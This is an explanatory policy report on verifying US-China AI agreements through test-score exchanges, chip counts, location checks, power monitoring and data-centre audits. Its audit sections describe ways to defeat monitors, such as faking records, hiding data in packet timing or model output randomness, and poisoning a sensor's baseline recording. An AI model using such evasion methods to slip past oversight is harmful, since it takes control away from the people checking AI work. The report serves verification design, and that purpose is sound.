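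The hardest gap to close is the stronger model that a developer keeps in its laboratory. The developer's scores for its released models can be accurate and still give a rival false reassurance. Even a model's name is a poor guide to its capability, since the version of Claude Mythos Preview that AISI tested in May performed better than the one it tested in April.

Developers sometimes disclose such models voluntarily. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its upcoming Astra model had reached the company's "Critical" level for cyber attack. A model can reach that level by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. Chinese officials could therefore read about the danger months before AISI published its Zero Energy results.

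A voluntary announcement doesn't show what other companies have chosen not to announce. The exchange should therefore cover the most capable model that each developer has on a fixed date, even if the developer doesn't plan to sell it. The rival would still need evidence that no better model existed, and an audit would have to establish whether the tested model was the one in use. Legal protection for whistleblowers, which the UN Scientific Advisory Board includes among its options, would make a false statement riskier, because any employee who knew of a hidden model could expose it.

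### Whether a high score reassures or alarms

A test score can calm or alarm a rival, depending on what the rival believed before. Kimi K3's results would reassure Washington if it had feared that a Chinese model could break into hardened networks. The same results would worry a government that had thought Chinese models harmless, because Kimi K3 did take over a small company network once.

How far a rival should trust a score depends partly on the motives of whoever discloses it. Companies usually want high scores because they attract customers, and DeepSeek's model looked better on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose than on CAISI's. A government that feared sabotage might instead press its companies for low scores, and that bias is harder to detect.

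GLM-5.3 is the closest real case of a published score provoking a competitor. The Chinese company Z.ai released the model in August 2026 and published its scores on two cyber benchmarks, but held back the weights for two weeks while security partners evaluated the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* recounts that three days after the release, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned in a public post about open-weight models with such skills. But Brockman objected to open release, and his post does not show that OpenAI sped up its own work. The case is consistent with Ding's model, in which proof of danger can spur a rival, but does little to confirm it.

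The way test results are presented can make governments less willing to share them. When CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek models in 2025, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, called it an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI", as MeriTalk reported. Chinese officials who expect their results to be used in such a statement have little reason to share them. The two governments could agree to send each other results privately first and to publish them without rankings.

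Whether to publish a dangerous result depends partly on who can already use the model. OpenAI had launched GPT-6.2 Astra about two weeks before AISI reported on Zero Energy, so withholding the results would have hidden little from Beijing. Publication also helped defenders, because Britain's National Cyber Security Centre used the findings to urge organisations to reassess their resilience. If the model is unreleased and an announcement might spur competitors, the governments could privately tell each other only whether any model in their country had passed the agreed level, without naming the developer or describing how the model reached it.

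## Counting chips and computing power

A count of a country's chips helps a rival estimate what models the country could build next, whereas a test score describes a model that already exists. The number of chips limits how large a training run the country can finish in a given time. The same chips also run finished models, so the count gives some idea of how many copies the country could use at once.

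American officials and companies are already getting better at counting chips, but they are doing it to keep chips out of China. This gives Beijing a reason to hide the chips it would be asked to declare in a disclosure.

### The comparison with uranium

Proposals for international control of AI often borrow from nuclear inspections, with chips in place of uranium. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual reasons. Large clusters of chips are physical and measurable, sellers can refuse to supply a buyer, and the chips come from very few suppliers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the fast memory that goes with them, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

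Chips differ from uranium in other ways too. Inspectors can measure the physical difference between uranium for a bomb and uranium for a power station, but an operator can use the same chips to serve customers one week and train a secret model the next. Uranium also has to be on site to be used, while a company in Shanghai can rent chips in Malaysia over the internet.

The most serious difference is that the minimum amount of uranium needed for a bomb changes little from year to year, while the compute needed for a given AI ability keeps falling as methods improve. There is no agreement on how much compute is dangerous. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals to ban training runs above a fixed size. The strictest sets the limit at 10²⁴ operations, and the two most permissive at 10²⁷, a thousand times higher.

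### Six ways to count

Ansari rates 20 mechanisms for monitoring or controlling chips by readiness. Some could be deployed now, some are "near-term" (they need engineering but no new research), some still need research, and a few are speculative. The mechanisms that a treaty between rivals would need most are generally the least ready. For example, a tamper-proof counter of operations inside each chip would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely. The methods below could give a rougher count sooner.

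| Method | What it can show | Readiness | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sales and customs records** | Who bought the chips | Deployable now | Buyers can resell through third countries |
| **Chip registry** | Each chip's owner and location, from factory to disposal | Near-term | It misses undeclared older chips and factories that don't take part |
| **Site inspection** | Whether the declared chips are in the building | Deployable now | It takes a lot of staff and covers only known sites |
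| **Satellite images** | Where the large data centres are | Deployable now | Small sites look like ordinary buildings |
| **Electricity records** | Large, steady loads | Deployable now for rough detection | Other kinds of computing look similar, and the power company has to cooperate |
| **Location check by signal delay** | That a chip is within a certain distance of a known server | Near-term | It works only on chips that are online and built to answer |

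Records are better at showing who owns chips than where they are. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but found the buildings housing only about 15% of the total. It searched only for large sites, so a more thorough search would find more. Customs data can also expose smuggling routes, for instance when a country with few data centres suddenly imports far more chips than it could use.

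A registry would give every chip an identity at the factory and record each later transfer. This is practical while so few factories make advanced chips. But a smuggler could copy one chip's identity onto another. Tiny manufacturing differences between chips might serve as fingerprints that are harder to copy, though Ansari notes this needs more research.

Inspectors could check a registry without examining every chip. If 5% of the chips listed for a building are missing, an inspector who asks to see 60 of the listed chips, chosen at random by serial number, has about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95). This check reveals only chips that have left a declared building.

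Location checks rely on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random message and times how long the chip takes to sign it with a secret key and return it. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and no signal is faster. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the message has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. It is probably closer, because signals in glass fibre are slower and cables rarely run straight. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem nearer.

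Singapore is about 3,800 kilometres from Shanghai, so a chip smuggled there from Singapore could not reply to a server in Singapore in less than about 25 milliseconds. The check would be less useful for a chip that was supposed to be in Taipei, which is well within 1,500 kilometres of Shanghai. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Nvidia's H100 chips already contain secure hardware that could sign the replies.

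A smuggler who extracted a chip's secret key could leave a small device in Singapore to respond to the server in the chip's place. Ansari thinks a state laboratory could extract the keys from a few chips but not from thousands. Leaving the chip disconnected would be simpler, and the server would then record only that the chip had stopped responding.

### What a power meter would show

An outside observer can turn a building's electricity use into a rough estimate of computing power. The size of a training run is

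*C* = *N* × *R* × *u* × *t*,

where *N* is the number of chips, *R* is the number of operations each can do per second, *u* is the share of that speed the run achieves, and *t* is the time in seconds. Take 100,000 H100-class chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40% of full speed for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds:

*C* = 100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ operations.

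This is 30 times the threshold at which the European Union's AI Act places extra duties on a developer. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and its share of the servers, network and cooling can double that, so the whole site would draw about 140 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten assume only about one kilowatt per chip, which gives 100 megawatts.

Newer chips do more with the same electricity. A chip from Nvidia's Blackwell generation does about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and needs about two kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment. The same run would need about 44,000 of them and draw about 90 megawatts. With 100,000 of them, the developer could finish the run in 40 days, drawing about 200 megawatts.

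Suppose American analysts see a Chinese site draw a steady 140 megawatts for 90 days but don't know which chips are inside. If the chips are H100s running at 30% of full speed, they could have done about 2 × 10²⁶ operations. If they are Blackwells running at 50%, they could have done 6 × 10²⁶, or twice that if the developer used less precise arithmetic, which these chips do faster. The estimate varies by a factor of about five even if the site did nothing but train one model. The site may instead have trained ten smaller models or served customers, and finding out would require an audit.

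The analysts could at least find a site of this size. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, mainly because of their cooling equipment. A building for 10,000 H100s needs only about 2,000 square metres, and few buildings that small have large cooling towers. Smaller sites are harder to identify, since the cooling units for 1,000 H100s look like those on a hospital or hotel, and a site with 100 H100s fits entirely in a 12-metre container.

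The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study, in which an automated classifier found every data centre above that size and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies can probably do better, but someone trying to hide a site could make detection harder. Koopmanschap and Barten think that between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s could be deliberately hidden, though they consider the upper end difficult.

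Electricity records have a similar limit. A 10-megawatt load that hardly varies between day and night is unusual, but cryptocurrency mines produce one as well as AI data centers, and the US government has identified 137 of these mines in the United States. Ansari found no published study of how often power data would lead analysts to mistake other computing for AI training. Analysts would also need a Chinese power company to hand over its records, whereas they can collect satellite images without anyone's permission.

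A site just under 10 megawatts could hold about 5,000 Blackwell chips and would need more than two years to finish the run in the example. Finishing in 90 days would take about nine such sites working together. Small companies have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) using computers on different continents, but it is unclear whether this approach can keep up with frontier training.

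### Chips missing from the count

The owners of 4.5 million of the 20.2 million chips are not individually known. About 1.1 million of these are attributed to China and most of the rest to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of them, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat that million as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. Most of those chips probably belong to ordinary businesses, but a tenth of them would be enough for the run in the example if they were all H100s.

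Estimates of smuggling vary widely. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China during 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. Ansari quotes another assessment that calls the diversion "relatively small and insignificant". The central estimate would be small beside China's 1.1 million or more chips, but larger than the whole cluster in the example. American authorities are still investigating the best-known current case, in which Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, is suspected of smuggling Nvidia chips into China. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that members of Congress are also asking whether officials mishandled the investigation.

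Smuggled chips are physically in China, but Chinese companies also rent computing power in other countries. Computing power rented in Malaysia, for example, would appear in Malaysia's total or in that of the American company that owns the building. A useful disclosure would therefore have to cover the chips a country's companies use abroad as well as those on its territory. Cloud companies already keep the necessary records for billing, although a customer can split its work among several providers.

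The number of chips that China makes itself may be the hardest to check. Assessments of its industry range from generations behind in some kinds of manufacturing equipment to near parity with recent Western chip designs. An American registry would not cover Chinese factories, so the United States would depend on China's figures unless China admitted inspectors. Export controls may make this problem worse over time. Ansari cites a model in which overly strict controls lead the rival to develop its own industry faster. China would then replace chips recorded by American companies with domestic ones that only it can count.

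### American rules in December 2026

The United States allows some AI chip sales to China. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how the Commerce Department reviews applications to export certain chips there. The text filed with the Federal Register limits shipments of a product to China and Macau to half the volume that US customers receive. The US government should therefore have a good record of the chips China buys legally.

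A much stricter rule took effect on 19 November. BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions (BIS, 2026). *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) notes that such sites will come under much closer scrutiny. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will use the chips to provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need a licence, whoever the final customer is, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States.

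The licensing threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 of them. They would draw about one megawatt, a tenth of the smallest load satellites can reliably detect, so officials will have to rely on sales records and customer checks. A company that wanted to rent 100,000 H100s without a licence would have to spread them over more than 130 sites. Those sites could not share work over a network, because the rule would then treat them as one. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

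Congress may add a chip-tracking law. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that on 3 December the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The text appeared on 8 December, and the House had yet to vote on it. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the bill would require businesses to track their chips and the Commerce Department to license remote access. A former White House official told them that the bill would also ban Blackwell exports to China for 18 months.

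The tracking provisions come from the Chip Security Act. A House committee's version from March gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a way of checking whether exported chips have been diverted. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) describes the options as inspections, statements by companies, or signals from the chips. An industry group that includes Nvidia had called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's representatives told him the company could do the tracking.

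The options differ greatly in strength. A company's statement about its own chips gives a rival, or the Commerce Department, almost nothing to verify. Rehman, who stresses that she has no legal training, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that the March text calls only for "periodic" inspections. A smuggler who knows when inspectors are coming can prepare for them. For a transparency step, the two governments should agree on inspections with very short notice or none.

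On 30 November, before the law required it, Nvidia announced that smaller cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which verifies the identity and location of chips. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software uses data from the servers and the delay in their communications. It already covers more than 100,000 chips, so large-scale location checks seem feasible, although that is only about one in 200 of the chips that Epoch AI counted. Honest customers may well cooperate. A reseller with business in Malaysia told Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, that he would gladly install the software if it helped his customers get chips approved.

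### Trackers and back doors

Beijing opposes these measures, and in July it denounced the three bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). It also suspects that a tracking feature could be a back door, a hidden way for outsiders to spy on a chip or control it. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, and cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors.

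The suspicion has some basis, even if the accusation was false. Some American researchers have proposed chips that stop working if nobody can verify their location, although a chip can report its location without giving Washington a way to switch it off. Ansari considers a flaw planted during design or manufacturing the most serious attack a state could make on such hardware, because it would affect a whole production run. Ansari is writing about a state that wants to evade the checks, but a Chinese official could fear the same kind of attack from the country that designed the chip.

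The two governments could make a tracker less threatening by publishing its design, letting Chinese engineers test samples, and leaving out any means of disabling the chip. The International Atomic Energy Agency can count a country's nuclear material but can't shut down its reactors, and this is a good model for chips. Some researchers have instead suggested requiring several governments' approval to disable a chip, but nobody has worked out the details.

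Even well-engineered trackers in American chips would be unfair to China, because they would show Washington where some of China's computing power is without giving Beijing any information about American data centres. They would also reveal site locations, which are among the most useful facts for a saboteur. China is more likely to accept a count if the United States provides one in return and both countries report totals by region instead of addresses.

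US export controls also make an honest count risky for China. The total would include any smuggled chips, and Washington could use it to find and punish the suppliers. If Beijing left those chips out, American analysts might discover the gap and conclude that China was hiding a dangerous project. The two governments could avoid this by agreeing not to use the count to enforce export controls on chips already in China, but such an agreement would be hard to get through Congress, which wants to track chips to stop smuggling.

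### When an honest count misleads

Even if both countries solved all of these problems and exchanged complete and accurate totals, those totals would become a weaker indicator each year of what either side's models can do.

Better training methods are the main reason. If they cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, a model that takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations today would take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ in two years. A 10-megawatt site with today's Blackwell chips could finish that run in about 90 days. A model that now requires a data centre visible from space could then be trained in one that satellites might miss. If the requirement only halves each year, the same drop would take a little over three years. Ansari does not measure the actual rate, which probably varies from one ability to another.

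Counting chips remains useful as training methods improve, because better methods also help the country with more chips. If the United States has ten times as much compute as China and both use the same methods, the United States can still train larger models. Comparing the two totals may therefore remain a fair guide to who can lead, even after the individual totals have stopped being a guide to what is dangerous. But a government that fears a specific ability, such as breaking into hardened networks, cares whether its rival has that ability at all.

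*Distillation*, in which one model learns from the outputs of another, also weakens the link between chips and ability. Training the larger model can take far more computing than making the copy. A developer could train a large "teacher" model, never release it, and use it to produce a small model below any reporting threshold. The teacher could also belong to another country. The American accusation in September was that six Chinese companies had copied American models this way. If it was correct, China's chip total would understate what those companies' models can do.

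Developers can also improve a model after the main training run. Adjusting it for a particular task usually takes less than 1% of the original compute, according to work that Ansari cites. Users can get more out of a model by letting it work for longer. In the British tests, the same models completed much longer hacking tasks when they had a larger token budget. A count of large training runs would miss both kinds of improvement, so a count of all chips, which would at least include the hardware used for them, is the better figure to exchange.

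A low chip total is therefore weak evidence that a country's models are harmless. An American official who learned that a Chinese developer had only 50,000 chips might be wrongly reassured, as some officials were before DeepSeek released R1. This mistake is less likely if the two sides also exchange test results. If a country's models score much higher than its chip total would suggest, its developers may have found better methods or copied another model, or the country may have undeclared chips. The official would not know which, but would know not to rely on the low total.

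## Auditing what the chips were used for

An official who fears a secret training run needs to know what a country's chips were used for, because a chip count shows only what the country could do with them.

Mauricio Baker of RAND and his co-authors break the problem into four questions in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Did the developer do the work it declared? Does that work meet the agreed rules, such as a limit on size? Did the declared chips do anything else? Does the developer have chips it never declared? A cheat will exploit the question inspectors are worst at answering. If inspectors would catch 95% of lies about declared chips but find only 30% of hidden clusters, a cheat will build a hidden cluster and face a 30% chance of detection.

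Some claims don't require answers to all four questions. A developer can show that customers are using the same model that testers examined by proving facts about its declared work alone, but to show that it has trained nothing more powerful, it has to account for every chip it has. The early steps could therefore concentrate on proving what a developer did, and later steps could address what it did not do.

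### One audit from start to finish

Suppose a Chinese developer tells Washington that a data centre with 100,000 chips spent three months only running a finished model for customers. One way to check this is to re-run samples of the work, as Baker and colleagues describe, and also use a recording device that Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) designed in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*.

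The developer declares which model it ran and keeps a full, private record of every request and answer. A device on the cables into and out of the data centre computes hashes of the traffic and sends only the hashes to the American inspectors. The hashes commit the developer to its record without revealing it, as with the secret tasks in an exchange of test scores.

Data leaves the building in small packets called frames. Suppose each frame carries one token and the device makes one hash for every 150 frames. If one customer's answer has 120 tokens and the next has 70, one hash covers all of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second. The developer keeps an index so that it can find the two requests behind that hash when the inspectors ask about it.

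Some weeks later, the inspectors pick hashes at random. The developer sends the matching requests and the model to a small computing centre that both governments guard, like the one proposed for testing models. The Americans supply and protect the computers there, and the Chinese control what information leaves. The centre reruns the requests through the model. If the new frames produce the same hash, the declared model almost certainly did that work. The inspectors learn only whether the hashes matched.

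If enough samples match, the chips had little time left for anything else. This inference also requires knowing how fast the chips work, because a developer could claim that serving customers took all of the chips' time when it took half. Baker and colleagues would therefore put sensors on the power supply and check whether the declared work accounts for all the power used.

A mismatch may have an innocent cause, such as a faulty chip or a lost record, so the inspectors would first ask for an explanation. If that failed, they could investigate the site, demand more intrusive checks, or ask the developer to pause the cluster. The two governments should agree on this sequence before the first audit, or a suspicious rival may treat the first unexplained mismatch as proof of cheating.

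### How many records to check

To hide a training run, the developer would have to fill the missing time with invented customer traffic. If a share *f* of the records is false and the inspectors check *n* of them at random, their chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If 1% of the records are false, 300 random checks have a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ chance, or about 95%, of finding at least one false record. The same 300 checks work almost as well for a billion records as for a million. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks would give a 96% chance of catching falsification of 0.1% of the records. As a rough rule, a 95% chance of detection takes 3/*f* checks, where *f* is the fraction of records that are false.

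The formula assumes that re-running a false record always exposes it. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might produce records that pass even though its chips never did the work. For example, it could store one genuine answer and send it out thousands of times. If false records pass half the time, 300 checks give only a 78% chance of catching one. Accurate records can also fail. If 1% of them do, inspectors will find about three mismatches in every 300 checks even when a company is honest, and they will struggle to tell cheating from unreliable hardware.

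One percent is also a lot of computing at this scale. In the previous section's example, 100,000 chips did 3 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. One percent of that is three times the strictest limit in any proposed ban on large training runs. Inspectors would need about 900 checks to have a 95% chance of catching a hidden run at that limit.

Inspectors sample records only from declared clusters, so no number of checks will reveal work done on an undeclared one. A clean audit, like a chip count, could therefore be falsely reassuring.

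### Proving a claim without showing the data

Hashing is the cheapest of the privacy-preserving methods. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips producing 200 million tokens a second would need 1.26 billion gigabytes to store a year of full records, assuming very wasteful storage. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre.

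Hashes can reveal short messages, which would concern a developer. An inspector can't work backwards from a hash, but can guess a likely message, hash it and see whether the result matches. With one specialised chip, an inspector could discover any meaningful sequence of fewer than about seven tokens within a month. Hashing 100 frames together makes guessing infeasible.

*Confidential computing* relies on security features built into a chip, and could also let a rival test a private model. Both sides encrypt their data so that only the agreed program on that chip can read it. The chip then signs the result with a secret key, which shows that the agreed program produced it. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration by Anthropic, AISI and the non-profit OpenMined. Nvidia's two most recent generations of chips support the method. It usually slows large models only slightly,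 so the running cost is low for anyone who already has the chips.

Governments may not be able to trust this technology. Harack and the UN Scientific Advisory Board both doubt that it would withstand a determined state, though Harack thinks it is probably good enough for commercial models. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of this and related technology. Engineers often can't repair a flaw in the hardware itself, so the chips may have to be replaced. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100 chips would cost $120 billion.

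A *zero-knowledge proof* uses mathematics to convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, a person can prove to a colour-blind friend that two balls have different colours. The friend hides the balls, chooses whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. A person who couldn't tell the balls apart would have to guess, and would get 20 answers in a row right only about once in a million tries. The friend is convinced but doesn't learn which ball is which. In the same way, a developer could prove that a model with a particular hash produced a particular answer while keeping the model secret.

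Proving a calculation would remove the need to trust anyone's chip, but with present methods it takes far more computing than doing the calculation. Developers can prove claims about small models or short calculations, but not about a whole frontier training run. Re-running samples in a guarded centre is more practical for now.

### Getting a secret result past the device

A device on every cable of a data centre would give a spy excellent access. Cankaya and colleagues propose a design that uses optical splitters, simple glass parts that send a copy of a light signal down a second fibre, so that the two sides don't have to trust a shared processor. One splitter lets the Chinese side see everything that goes to the American inspectors and confirm that it consists only of hashes. Another lets the inspectors check that nobody altered the hashes on the way.

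The developer might also try to hide messages in its ordinary traffic. It could encode them in the numbers that network software can choose freely in a packet's header, or in the gaps between packets. The device overwrites those numbers with random ones that both sides helped to generate, so neither side controls them. It also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule.

These measures stop a developer from getting the result of hidden work out of the building, but the developer could still do the work and use a secretly trained model inside. The measures would be useless if data could leave by another route, such as a radio signal or a hard drive in somebody's bag, so guards would also have to watch the building.

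The largest leak left in the design is in the model's answers. Models generate text partly at random, and small rounding differences between calculations can change a word, so the re-run has to allow for some variation. A developer can use that variation to hide about 0.1 bits of data in each token. Even so, 200,000 chips producing 2,000 tokens a second each could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to get a one-terabyte model out in less than three days.

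Software that makes answers exactly repeatable would nearly close this leak. DeepSeek published such software in April 2026, reportedly with little loss of speed. Nobody has yet built the complete device, but Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, plus comparatively cheap parts.

### Reading a chip's electric current

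The current into a single chip may show whether it is training a model or serving customers, which a power meter for the whole building can't. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor around the supply cable of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip was idle, serving a model or training one. The detection software was trained only on permitted work and flagged everything else.

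It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained forbidden training, even when he disguised the training in five ways, such as alternating it with customers' requests. When he ran it as a continuous monitor, it caught all 188 hidden episodes, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

That is a very good result for a single chip. At a site with 100,000 chips, each with its own sensor, the same rate would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would need a stricter rule or a way to combine the signals. The model in the experiment was tiny by frontier standards, and Kimpson did not test an operator who keeps adjusting the disguise until the detector misses it.

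The easiest way to defeat the method is to cheat while inspectors first record the chip's normal work. Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340 that set the alarm threshold, and the software then missed one kind of hidden training completely. It gave no sign of failure, and even a test with an openly declared training job would not have exposed the problem. Inspectors would have to control the chips closely during that first recording.

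### Research that needs only a few chips

Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, asks how governments could check limits on research as well as on large training runs. He cites a study that found researchers had used less computing power than eight H100s, or about 10²¹ operations in total, to develop about half of the technical innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Scher knows of no method that could find every cluster of that size.

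An audit of a large data centre would probably miss such work too. In the 90-day example, 10²¹ operations are about three millionths of the total, so a 95% chance of catching them would take roughly 900,000 checks. This is a problem for Kreps's steps even though they don't restrict research, because such research can reduce the number of chips a country needs for a dangerous model.

Many ideas that look good in small experiments fail at full size, however, so a secret group would eventually want a big cluster, which is much harder to hide. Scher suggests reviewing the code of training runs on monitored clusters for unfamiliar methods, since these could reveal research done elsewhere. AI software could do the review and report only its conclusion, which would protect the developer's secrets. An unfamiliar method would be suspicious if such research were banned, but without a ban, leading developers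 routinely use unpublished methods, and the review would flag nearly all of them.

### Asking the people who would know

Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies are probably the best means of finding covert projects. Developing a frontier model takes many people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. The sampling formula gives a rough estimate of how likely it is that someone would report a violation. If each person independently had a 1% chance of doing so, the chance of at least one report would be 94% for a project with 287 people and 18% for a project with 20.

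A government that wanted to cheat would choose a small, loyal team and watch it closely. The team could shrink further as AI systems take over more of the research. Baker and colleagues expect some people would still have to lead the organisation and maintain the data centres.

Governments can make reporting easier. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher would also offer asylum to the whistleblower's family. Baker and colleagues suggest regular private meetings between staff and inspectors. If every employee has to attend, going to a meeting doesn't identify anyone as a whistleblower. Beijing would have to authorise the meetings and agree on the questions in advance, because a Chinese engineer who spoke to American inspectors could otherwise face spying charges.

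Interviews can also expose a violation that nobody intends to report, because people who are lying have to keep their stories consistent with each other. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the plants they visit. An official from the employee's country could sit in to prevent misconduct by the inspectors, but the employee would probably be less candid.

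Inspectors could even work at an AI laboratory full time, as US regulators have done at every nuclear power plant in the country since 1978. Rivals are unlikely to accept this early on because of the transparency-security trade-off.

### How ready the methods are

Baker and colleagues propose combining six layers of verification. Ideally, each layer would be enough on its own. Together they would be harder to defeat, because someone who tampered with a sensor would also need their coworkers to keep quiet about it. The table applies the layers to an American audit of a Chinese data centre.

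| Layer | What Washington would have to trust | What Beijing would have to trust | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Security features in the chips** | That Chinese specialists have not broken them | That the chip's maker left no back door | Available, but probably breakable by a great power |
| **Taps on network cables** | That no data leaves by another route | That the taps send out only what both sides agreed | Needs engineering and trials |
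| **Power sensors, with re-runs of sample work** | The first recording of normal work | The sensors, and the security of the centre that repeats the work | Early experiments |
| **Whistleblowers** | That staff dare to report, and that their reports are genuine | That staff report violations and not trade secrets | Could start soon |
| **Interviews** | That staff can't all lie convincingly | That inspectors keep to the agreed questions | Could start soon |
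| **National intelligence** | Its own spies and analysts | Nothing, as it need not consent | Already in use |

In their July 2025 survey, Harack and colleagues allowed five years for the work of making rules about data centres verifiable. They rated sharing knowledge about AI's risks as already verifiable, if the government sharing it accepts that others might misuse it. They rated rules for AI weapons as barely verifiable and expected them to remain difficult to verify.

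Harack and colleagues expect devices outside the chip to arrive sooner than new features inside it. A focused effort might design, build and install the external devices within months. In their survey, they deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, including that developers will learn to train large models across many small sites.

Since then, Kimpson has tested a sensor on one chip, and Cankaya and colleagues have designed a device that nobody has built. This is useful progress, but far from a trial at a working data centre with a government trying to cheat. The five-year figure also depends on a serious effort, which neither government has announced.

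### From a company's auditor to a rival's inspector

Leading American developers will soon have outside auditors for other reasons. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with the White House that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). At a meeting on 3 December, they agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027.

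Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the agreement sets no date for the auditors to finish their work. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to give the agreement legal force.

These auditors will monitor the safety of models. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies' controls should ensure that models don't get into computer systems in unexpected ways. Such controls could help prevent an accident like the one in the Chinese port, or help a company notice one sooner. But an auditor could approve them without learning what most of the company's chips had been used for. Beijing would also have little reason to believe the result, because the company hires the auditor and none of the commitments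 the White House announced in December requires anyone to publish the findings.

China relies on its government instead. Under the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since 2023, a company whose public service could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator, so it can't choose a lenient private auditor. But the tests focus on the content that models produce, including political content. The measures also exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public in China, which would include a secret frontier model.

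A certificate from a Chinese regulator gives Washington little assurance, because it comes from the government Washington wants to check. A report by an American auditor does not give Beijing much more. Domestic audits can still provide a base for international ones, because they give auditors practice and require companies to keep good records.

Those records would be most useful if companies began sealing them now, because nobody can create trustworthy hashes in 2029 of work done in 2027. Each government could require its developers to hash their records in the same format and deposit the hashes with the other government. Neither side would have to agree yet to let anyone inspect the records. The number of hashes would show how busy a data centre was, but companies could hide this by sending them at a constant rate.

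The two countries could then try an audit at a commercial data centre with no military work. A national auditor from the developer's country could re-run the samples, while the rival government chose which hashes to check. To cheat, the developer would need the auditor's help, so more people would know about it. The rival would still depend on the auditor's honesty until the two governments had a computing centre that both guarded.

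## Putting the steps in order

Neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to let the other audit a data centre now, because that would be a far bigger concession than answering a monthly test message. The case for starting with small steps is that they can give each government enough evidence about the other to risk a larger one. Whether this works depends on what the small steps prove and how much time there is.

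### An arms race in reverse

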